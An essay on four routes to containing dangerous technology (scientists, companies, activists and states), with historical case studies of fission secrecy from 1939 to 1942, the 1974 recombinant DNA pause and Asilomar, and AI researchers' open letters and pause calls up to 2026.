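# Containing AI through scientists, companies, activists or the state

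## Four routes to containment and how to judge them

Containment, in the politics of technology, means preventing, delaying or limiting the development or use of a technology because of its dangers. People have tried it on nuclear fission, genetic engineering, toxic chemicals, several kinds of weapon and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Four groups make these attempts. Scientists agree among themselves not to run an experiment or publish a result. Companies decline to build or sell a product. Activists campaign until the technology's backers decide it is no longer worth pursuing. States pass laws, refuse licences, attach conditions to funding, restrict exports and sign treaties.

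Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, did much to popularise the word "containment", as did his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). In the extract reproduced in Coll Rowe's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), he defines it as an ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down" technologies at any stage. An ability can go unused, so a definition based on what people did is easier to check against history. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas prefers the word "restraint". In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, he uses it for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, with delay as the milder option. Containment covers both, but not the more technical sense that Suleyman also uses in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which is securing and controlling one particular AI system. A company could do that very well without anyone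 containing the technology.

### What there is to contain

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Maas, distinguishes between the research, development, deployment and use of AI systems. The same stages apply to most technologies. Physicists who keep a paper out of a journal restrict research, and a government that cancels a prototype restricts development. A company that holds back a finished product restricts deployment, and a city that forbids its police to run facial recognition restricts use. A moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed stop to a defined activity for a set time or until a condition is met, can apply at any stage.

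The choice of stage matters because a few laboratories may do the research, while millions of people may use the result. Suleyman argues for acting early on the grounds that inventors lose control of their inventions once other people have them. Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, but the public used it for music. Another of his examples, however, shows why early restraint is harder to justify, even though it is easier to organise. Refrigerator makers had no idea that their coolants would damage the ozone layer, so nobody had a reason to ask them to stop when only a handful of firms were involved.

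A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose models. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Further training then makes the model useful and shapes how it responds. All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips in data centres and is measured in arithmetic operations. Because chips are physical and expensive, outsiders can measure compute and withhold it. Private contracts can restrict it too. Fortune (2025) reported, when the restriction ended, that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had used a compute threshold to cap the size of the models Microsoft could train. It had also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all tasks) on its own.

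### How each route exerts force

Scientists can affect a colleague's standing, and they run or advise many of the gatekeepers, such as journals, conferences and funders, whose consent others need to proceed. They cannot fine or imprison anyone. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, counts research culture, open letters and conferences among the means by which scientists steer technology. One of her examples is a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that required authors to add a statement on the ethical and social consequences of their work. A researcher who refuses such a demand risks losing a publication, which matters to an academic but hardly at all to a secret weapons laboratory or a company that does not publish. Experts also don't usually decide alone how society governs a technology. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published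 by Issues in Science and Technology, looks back at early nuclear weapons, 1970s biotechnology and forensic tools such as the polygraph, and scientists and technologists did not have sole say in any of the three.

Companies have more direct control because they own the product. They can decline to build it, sell it only to some customers, or stop supplying a component that others need. A large buyer can also press its suppliers. Rules that companies or researchers set for themselves to protect third parties, with little state involvement, are usually called self-governance. Their weakness is enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes self-regulation in the AI industry as resting on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure, and notes that a certificate means little unless a trusted third party backs it. An industry could create such a body, but companies would then no longer simply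 be vouching for themselves. Self-governance lacks verification, meaning checks that let outsiders confirm that a promised restraint is being kept. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that frontier AI companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that no institution can compel them under those commitments to delay or withdraw a model.

Activists can withhold only their money, votes and labour, so they put pressure on people who have more power, such as a retailer worried about its brand, a minister who might lose a seat, or a planning board facing an angry public gallery. Sometimes they also cause delays themselves through lawsuits or obstruction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell tried both the scientists' route and this one against nuclear weapons. He signed the manifesto that led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists, and he also founded the Committee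 of 100, which, as Sundaram recounts, used civil disobedience to voice popular fear and discontent with government policy. A campaign's influence lasts about as long as public attention to it, unless someone turns its demand into a contract or a statute.

State control means restraint backed by law, licences, funding conditions, export rules or treaties. Because a state can punish, it can restrain people who don't care about their colleagues' opinion or a boycott. But its control stops at the border and depends on officials finding out what is going on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using hardware to address both problems. Companies would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, and only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems. Access to the newest chips could also depend on taking part,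 so the state would be using companies' control over supply.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Such borrowing is common and often happens without any law. Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the threat of state regulation that leads private actors to restrain themselves. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl define hierarchy as legislative and executive decisions, and allow that the shadow may include inducements as well as threats. Faced with such a threat, firms consider how likely legislators are to act and what they would do.

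Suppose a law would cost a firm L. The chance of that law is p if the industry does nothing and q if the industry restrains itself, and restraint costs the firm c. Restraint then saves the firm money when c < (p − q)L. An idle threat won't motivate restraint, because p is close to zero. Neither will a law that is coming whatever the industry does, because q is then as high as p. Since both chances depend on how the whole industry behaves, each firm would rather its competitors paid c.

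The evidence for the effect is decent but mixed. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in Europe and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to take part. In the paper and PVC industries, firms also needed at least a weak continuing threat to carry out the agreements, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

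Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found the opposite in freight transport. In 1997, firms that combined road and rail transport agreed on the basic parameters of two standard European containers. In 2003 the European Commission signalled that it might legislate to promote the standard. Road hauliers, coastal shippers and barge operators, who had stayed away because taking part was expensive, then joined in to change the standard or kill it. The consensus collapsed, and the standards body never called a vote. This is a single case and did not involve containing a danger, so it does not overturn the general finding. But it shows that a threat of legislation can backfire when the possible law would make the industry's own rule binding on everybody, because the rule then becomes worth fighting over.

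The four routes rarely operate alone. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) compares six historical efforts, calls the idea of "pure" self-governance mistaken, and notes that governments usually codify the rules afterwards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the emerging consensus on frontier AI rules as a "coevolution" between governments and companies. This makes it hard to credit any one route. If a company shelves a product a month before a vote on banning it, the company made the decision, but legislators and probably campaigners gave it the reason to.

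### Is containment possible at all?

Wally Boston's review, *The Coming Wave*, notes that Suleyman's book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible". Suleyman argues from history that general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the economy, start with a few precarious experiments, prove valuable, become cheaper and spread. Next Big Idea Club's summary, *The Coming Wave*, calls such proliferation "the default". According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread worldwide, with the 25th now under way.

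Suleyman still ends the book with a programme for containment, ranging from audits of AI models to treaties, and critics have focused on that programme. The Air University reviewer thinks that Suleyman overstates the threat and reports that he himself admits his options are unrealistic. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology finds the policy proposals problematic. By November 2025 Suleyman was leading a Microsoft team to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. At the same time, he wrote that containment is necessary and that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to guarantee safety. The obstacle he named is that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

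The count of 24 is flawed because a technology is called "general-purpose" only after it has spread. The list leaves out any technologies that failed to spread, however many there were, so we can't use it to estimate how often containment works.

Maas lists technologies that states abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. Neither were aircraft with nuclear engines, and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered never produced a weapon. Many people at the time thought such developments inevitable. Maas adds that the list is probably too short, since it includes only documented cases. People remember the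 weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the machines that were never built, which later readers tend to assume could never have worked.

Maas raises the objection that many of these technologies were dropped because they were expensive or useless, and he accepts much of it. In some of his cases, decision-makers did think the technology unviable, too costly or redundant. In others, the cause was political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases".

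That concession shrinks the list considerably. The list includes the flying shuttle, which weavers could have had thousands of years before 1733 but apparently nobody thought of, and French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the state's elite. Neither is a case of containment, because danger played no part in either. The point about undercounting is also weaker than it looks. Unrecorded abandoned projects surely exist, but there is no reason to think that fear ended a larger share of them than of the recorded ones, and projects dropped for mundane reasons leave fewer records. The remaining cases support the modest but useful claim that people have sometimes given up powerful technologies for reasons other than failure, so "someone will build it anyway" is a prediction that needs evidence.

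Maas, like Suleyman, doubts that this helps much with AI. The technologies that single actors gave up tended to need long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often one institution owned the whole line of work, or the public disliked it. Maas judges these features absent or weaker in AI, and says that AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT gave the industry a mass-market product, and long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell has become even less common in AI since then. Of these features, public dislike is the most open to change.

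### Five questions

We probably can't say in general whether containment is possible, but individual cases can show when it worked and how much it achieved. The same five questions apply to the physicists of 1939 and to a city council that bans facial recognition.

1. What did people stop? A halt to one kind of experiment, product or customer may leave a close substitute untouched, and a company that cancels a release may carry on with development.

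2. For how long? A few months can be enough to write safety rules. They achieve little if everyone simply waits.

3. Who held out? A holdout is an actor able to pursue the technology who does not join the restraint or does not keep to it. How much one holdout matters depends on the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Sundaram discusses, imagines inventions as balls drawn from an urn, one of which may be black: a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Against a black ball, nine compliant laboratories out of ten may be worth very little. Where harm grows with the number of users, partial restraint does partial good.

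4. What would have happened anyway? The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe it directly. Useful clues are what comparable actors did without the restraint, what the decision-makers wrote before they decided, and whether work resumed once the restraint ended. The objection about costly and useless technologies belongs here.

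5. Did the restraint survive when it became expensive? Giving up a weapon that the generals never wanted proves little about anyone's resolve. The harder test comes when a rival pulls ahead or customers are waiting with money, and a frontier AI company faces both at once.

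## Scientists' moratoria on nuclear fission and recombinant DNA

The two best-known cases of scientists restraining their own field are the secrecy physicists imposed on nuclear fission research in 1939 and 1940, and the pause biologists called in 1974 on some kinds of genetic engineering. Loke judged them the most successful of the six historical efforts he studied. The physicists continued their experiments but tried to keep the results from Germany, whereas the biologists stopped certain experiments for fear that the experiments themselves might make people ill.

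### Szilard's appeal, 1939

In nuclear fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, and splits it. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, slowly in a reactor or almost instantly in a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how, in 1935, Szilard urged colleagues in Britain to share dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. They correctly thought his proposed reaction wouldn't work, and suspected he wanted to make money from his patent.

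News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, then unemployed, wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions. By Szilard's account, Fermi put the odds of a chain reaction at about one in ten, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that one in ten is not remote if you may die of it.

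On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the most likely to make the same measurements. He explained that physicists in New York might decide on secrecy and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Joliot-Curie received no cable, and in March his group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

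The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait.

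At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Szilard's circle also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, which published nearly all the important physics in the United States. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy could work, but he went along with the plan.

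Joliot-Curie's group refused, cabling around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons. Szilard replied that these were harmless delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French said they would publish anyway. Weart pieced together their other reasons from their recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting. Losing priority might also cost them the money to develop nuclear power. And they thought a bomb was many years off, which was true of the only kind anyone had yet imagined, one made of several tons of natural uranium.

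On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart says the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. He thinks the plan came very close to working. It is hard to say how much delay it would have caused. Only the French and the Columbia group were doing this experiment, which needed ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source, but German physicists already knew about fission and had good reason to look for neutrons.

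### Censorship by committee, 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government did not want to act as censor. Szilard asked the new federal uranium committee to consider a fund for young physicists, who would lose the chance to build a reputation if they could not publish. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who sat in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they felt necessary.

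For a while they withheld papers one at a time. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the most convenient candidate. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the dean who had decided for publication a year earlier, now sided with Szilard, and Fermi gave way. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium.

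The *Physical Review* of 15 June then carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted but hadn't noticed the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a recent member of the National Academy of Sciences, had already taken charge of a small subcommittee on uranium papers under the Academy's research council. On his own initiative, he had started writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary scheme. The journals would send papers on fission to his committee, whose members would read them by post. Harmless papers would be published, and a limited number of researchers would see the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with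 their original dates and thanks to the authors. Within a few weeks he controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any help from the government.

Working through gatekeepers gave Breit an advantage over Szilard, because he needed only the editors to agree, not every author. Timing also helped a lot. German troops were defeating France as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

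McMillan and Abelson's letter was a serious leak. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) report in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that German scientists learned from the letter that uranium gives rise to long-lived element 94, plutonium. Anyone familiar with the published theory of fission could then infer that plutonium might fuel a bomb.

### Did secrecy keep German physicists away from graphite?

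Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's value for carbon could conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists made their own measurement of carbon, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never had enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020) also says that Germany dropped graphite as a moderator because of a faulty measurement. The physicist Walther Bothe found a neutron diffusion length of about 35 centimetres in graphite, when the correct value was about 50. On this view, publishing Fermi's value would have revealed Bothe's mistake.

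Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and redid the calculation. The diffusion length, L, measures how far neutrons survive in a material. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus absorbs a neutron as a target area, or cross section, and both sides worked it out from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

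where N is the number of atoms per unit of volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, in which the neutron bounces off. Bothe and Fermi both used about 4 barns for σₛ (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). A modern simulation gives 4.93. Since a smaller σₛ means a larger σₐ, Bothe's figure of 9.2 thousandths of a barn for his Siemens graphite should have been about 7.7.

That is still more than twice the value for pure carbon, about 3.2, mainly because of boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite, measuring the ash and subtracting the result. But much of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so he attributed to the carbon absorption that the boron had caused. Fermi tested ash in the same month, January 1941, and was also puzzled to find less absorption than he expected.

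So Bothe was wrong about carbon, but he was right that the best graphite available to him wasn't pure enough. It contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the graphite that an American firm, National Carbon, later made for Fermi's first working reactor. The American graphite was purer mainly because it was made with an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Siemens had used American coke too, until imports stopped in January 1940.

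The German physicists also knew more than the older story suggests. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 for carbon in 1939, and the secret American value was 3.0, which Fermi probably reached through errors in his own experiment. By April 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron in the Siemens graphite. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding but still rejected graphite, because producing anything purer was practically impossible. Knowing Fermi's value might have led the Germans to look for boron a few months sooner, but it would not have given them clean coke. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have provided a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but Fermi had more than 350 tonnes for his first self-sustaining reactor.

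Popp and colleagues also think that Bothe's measurement was sound, but they date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940. If that date is right, secrecy mattered even less, because Anderson and Fermi had measured carbon only the month before. They also argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its whole nuclear effort cost an estimated 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the American project, and its scientists never worked out clearly how a bomb would function. Szilard couldn't have known this, and his precaution was reasonable. But the graphite story is poor evidence that scientists' secrecy stopped anyone from building a reactor or a bomb.

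Secrecy may even have encouraged the Soviet Union to pursue a weapon. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed their government harder to take the possibility seriously.

### The state takes over

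The physicists ran their own censorship for about two years. In June 1942 the US government brought the research groups together in the Manhattan Project, and the army took charge of secrecy. The government now controlled materials and people as well as papers. The FBI and military intelligence checked researchers' backgrounds, and the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, limited what each person could know.

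The government could also compel companies to produce what the physicists needed. In early 1941 National Carbon had told Szilard that producing boron-free graphite would take more research than it was willing to do. In 1942 the physicists returned with access to the highest wartime priority rating, and Park and colleagues recount that within a week the War Production Board had commandeered the company's capacity. Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction on 2 December. By August 1945 roughly 485,000 people had worked on the Manhattan Project.

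In August 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. The paper Szilard withheld in 1940 also served as leverage, because Einstein let the White House know that Szilard would publish it unless somebody stepped in. Szilard's group wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler and was willing to help build one for that purpose.

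After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of them. Many of the scientists now opposed secrecy. The Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. The FBI and a congressional committee pursued the federation, and officials used classification rules to silence critics. The American monopoly still ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested a bomb.

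### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from Simian Virus 40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the hybrid DNA into living *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that a fellow scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns that a bacterium able to live in the human gut might carry cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory. Berg discussed the risk with colleagues and friends and dropped the experiment.

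Concern soon spread beyond Berg's laboratory. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The participants were both excited and alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee, chaired by Berg, whose members published a letter in July 1974 calling on scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. Besides the risk from cancer genes, they feared that pathogenic bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had yet been harmed, and no data showed whether the experiments were safe. The committee acknowledged that the pause would postpone, and might end, some scientifically worthwhile work.

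Grace reports that everyone kept to the moratorium. Sundaram adds "as far as it is possible to know", a sensible qualification because the pause rested on trust. Scientists had good reasons to comply. The signatories were among the most eminent people in a small field, leading journals had printed their request, and the pause would last only until the conference.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

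The conference met for three days in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists, who had to hold their stories until the end. The organisers included the latest science as well as the risks, partly because they thought scientists would find a programme on the risks alone boring.

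The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each. Containment here meant keeping organisms from escaping the laboratory. It was partly physical, such as safer facilities and procedures, and partly biological. Biological containment used safer hosts (the organisms that receive the new DNA) and vectors (the carriers that take it into the cell), so that an escaped organism would be less likely to survive or spread. The most worrying experiments, including those with DNA from pathogenic organisms, would still have to wait. This partial lifting of the pause is probably why Grace says that Asilomar ended the moratorium, while Issues in Science and Technology says that it recommended an extension.

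James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. He, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, all Nobel laureates then or later, voted against the organisers' document. The sceptics had a point about the risk estimates, because the scheme's categories, though orderly, were educated guesses. Participants argued largely from intuition. Judging whether a hybrid organism could spread disease required expertise in virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, which Grace thinks most of them probably lacked.

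In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Scientists who ignored the 1974 letter had risked their colleagues' disapproval, but those who broke the guidelines risked losing their grants. The guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, although Grace reports that some researchers without NIH grants followed them voluntarily.

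On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a special hearing on the research that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to do in his city. The city created a review board and threatened a complete ban if the board failed to agree on acceptable rules. The board held public meetings twice a week throughout the autumn, where university scientists explained their projects to non-specialists and supporters of rival safety plans debated each other. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal rules. Residents had asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The ordinance also applied to research within the city limits, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by finding private money. Several other university towns, including Ann Arbor and Princeton,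 worked out their own rules.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the years as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on research with recombinant DNA.

### Does Asilomar deserve its reputation?

Scientists in other fields, including AI, still cite Asilomar as the model of responsible self-governance. The most common complaint is that it excluded the public, and the guest list supports this. Events in Cambridge suggest that the organisers had less to fear from the public than they may have thought. Non-specialists there, given several months and proper explanations, asked for inspections and let the work proceed. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT were already there, so this doesn't prove that the ordinance helped, but local regulation clearly did not drive the science away.

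The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, objects that they defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three days. Discussing weapons probably would not have restrained anyone who wanted them, such as the scientists in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. But molecular biologists would develop human genetic engineering themselves, so those at the meeting could at least have asked who should make decisions about it.

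Loke says that avoiding regulation by outsiders was a large motive for the conference. Self-interest doesn't make the rules bad, and the shadow of hierarchy depends on self-interest. A better test is whether the scientists were easier on themselves than outsiders would have been. Outsiders did get a say in Cambridge, and they were a little stricter than the scientists had been.

The main argument for Asilomar is that it gave scientists time to learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared, as it seems to have been. Scientists already knew that mutant organisms tend to be feeble, and they later discovered that DNA often moves between species in nature, so hybrids are less strange than they had supposed. In 2015 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, still considered natural organisms more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

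The moratorium taught scientists little of this, because they were not doing the experiments for those seven months. They learned most of it afterwards, under the guidelines, which allowed work to continue behind barriers while the evidence came in. The main achievement was a set of precautions that the NIH could loosen step by step, which the pause gave people time to write. If the risk was low all along, these precautions may have prevented very little. But Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results, and laboratories needed it whether or not the hybrids were dangerous.

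### Both cases against the five questions

The physicists stopped publishing results, while the biologists stopped a class of experiments. The biologists gave up more, but only temporarily, and neither group gave up a technology. Breit's committee made fission research easier to continue, because physicists could share findings with trusted colleagues without informing Germany.

The physicists' self-censorship lasted from June 1940 to June 1942, when the army took over. The general pause on recombinant DNA ran from July 1974 to February 1975, though some experiments remained on hold for longer. Both measures held until something more formal replaced them, so neither case shows whether a voluntary moratorium can last for a decade.

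Joliot-Curie was the decisive holdout in 1939. Once the French had published their fission results, the other physicists had little left to hide. German and Soviet physicists were never part of the plan for secrecy, since its purpose was to keep the results from them. The biologists had no known holdout in 1974, and their moratorium could have survived one better. A single laboratory that broke it would have added some risk of an accident, but would not have made everyone else's restraint pointless.

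It is clearer for fission than for recombinant DNA what would have happened without a moratorium. American physicists would have stopped publishing once their country entered the war in December 1941, as the Europeans had done in 1939, so their moratorium brought secrecy forward by about eighteen months. Germany would very probably not have had a bomb either way. In biology, Berg had dropped his experiment before anyone proposed a moratorium, and a few others might have done the same, but it is hard to believe that a whole field would have put off such promising work without the letter. The letter therefore probably did delay research, even if the delay prevented little harm.

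Neither moratorium required scientists to sacrifice much. The physicists' plan collapsed in 1939, when each group feared that the other would publish first, and succeeded in 1940, after the fall of France had made secrecy seem a duty and Breit had offered to protect their claims to priority. The biologists gave up several months of exciting research, but they all did so together, and the biotechnology companies that would later compete in the field had barely begun to appear. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke cites, argued in the early 2000s that this kind of voluntary consensus had since become much harder to achieve because the field had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition.

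## Open letters, refusals and resignations by AI researchers

AI researchers have tried to repeat what the biologists did in 1974, and once met in the same conference centre to do so. Most people who train frontier models work for the companies that own them, so they can also put pressure on those companies by refusing assignments, talking to the press or quitting, which the biologists never needed to do.

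### Principles and a delayed release, 2017 to 2019

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a meeting at Asilomar. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, which thousands of people and organisations later signed. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles did not specify any experiment that should stop, and there is no sign that any company changed a training date because of them.

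In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) find many of the principles vague. For instance, the signatories endorsed "healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers without explaining what makes an exchange healthy or why policymakers should be in harmony with an industry they may have to regulate. Blue and Hogan also object that an invitation-only meeting let the industry set the terms of the debate. Biologists had paused first and used the time to write rules, whereas the institute called for a pause six years after the principles, when companies already had products to sell.

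In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version. According to The Blaze, the company warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica of the full model in August. Development continued during the nine-month delay, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020. OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but it is at least as likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

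### A pause, then a ban

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but very few of them had any say over the training of frontier models.

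No company paused. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, blames fierce competition, China's advances, and returns too small to justify the money spent on each round of training. The signatories had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but no organisation existed that could verify it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have met part of the demand unintentionally. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

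In October 2025 the institute published its next big statement, which was shorter and went further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, as well as politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and eventually more than 100,000 others. By then it was closer to a public petition than to a scientists' moratorium. Microsoft still set up Suleyman's superintelligence team in November 2025.

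### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). An early version listed 1,171 of them, and KEYT later put the total at nearly 1,400. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

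The signatories feared that once AI systems could do AI research, capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, considers this wording masterful. The drafters avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign even if they thought it too early to intervene. But signing committed nobody to anything, and OpenAI could welcome the letter in a statement, quoted in CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, that put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

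Chief executives and chief scientists petitioned the US government for mechanisms to slow their own work, even though Amodei, for example, could have delayed Anthropic's next model without asking Washington. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

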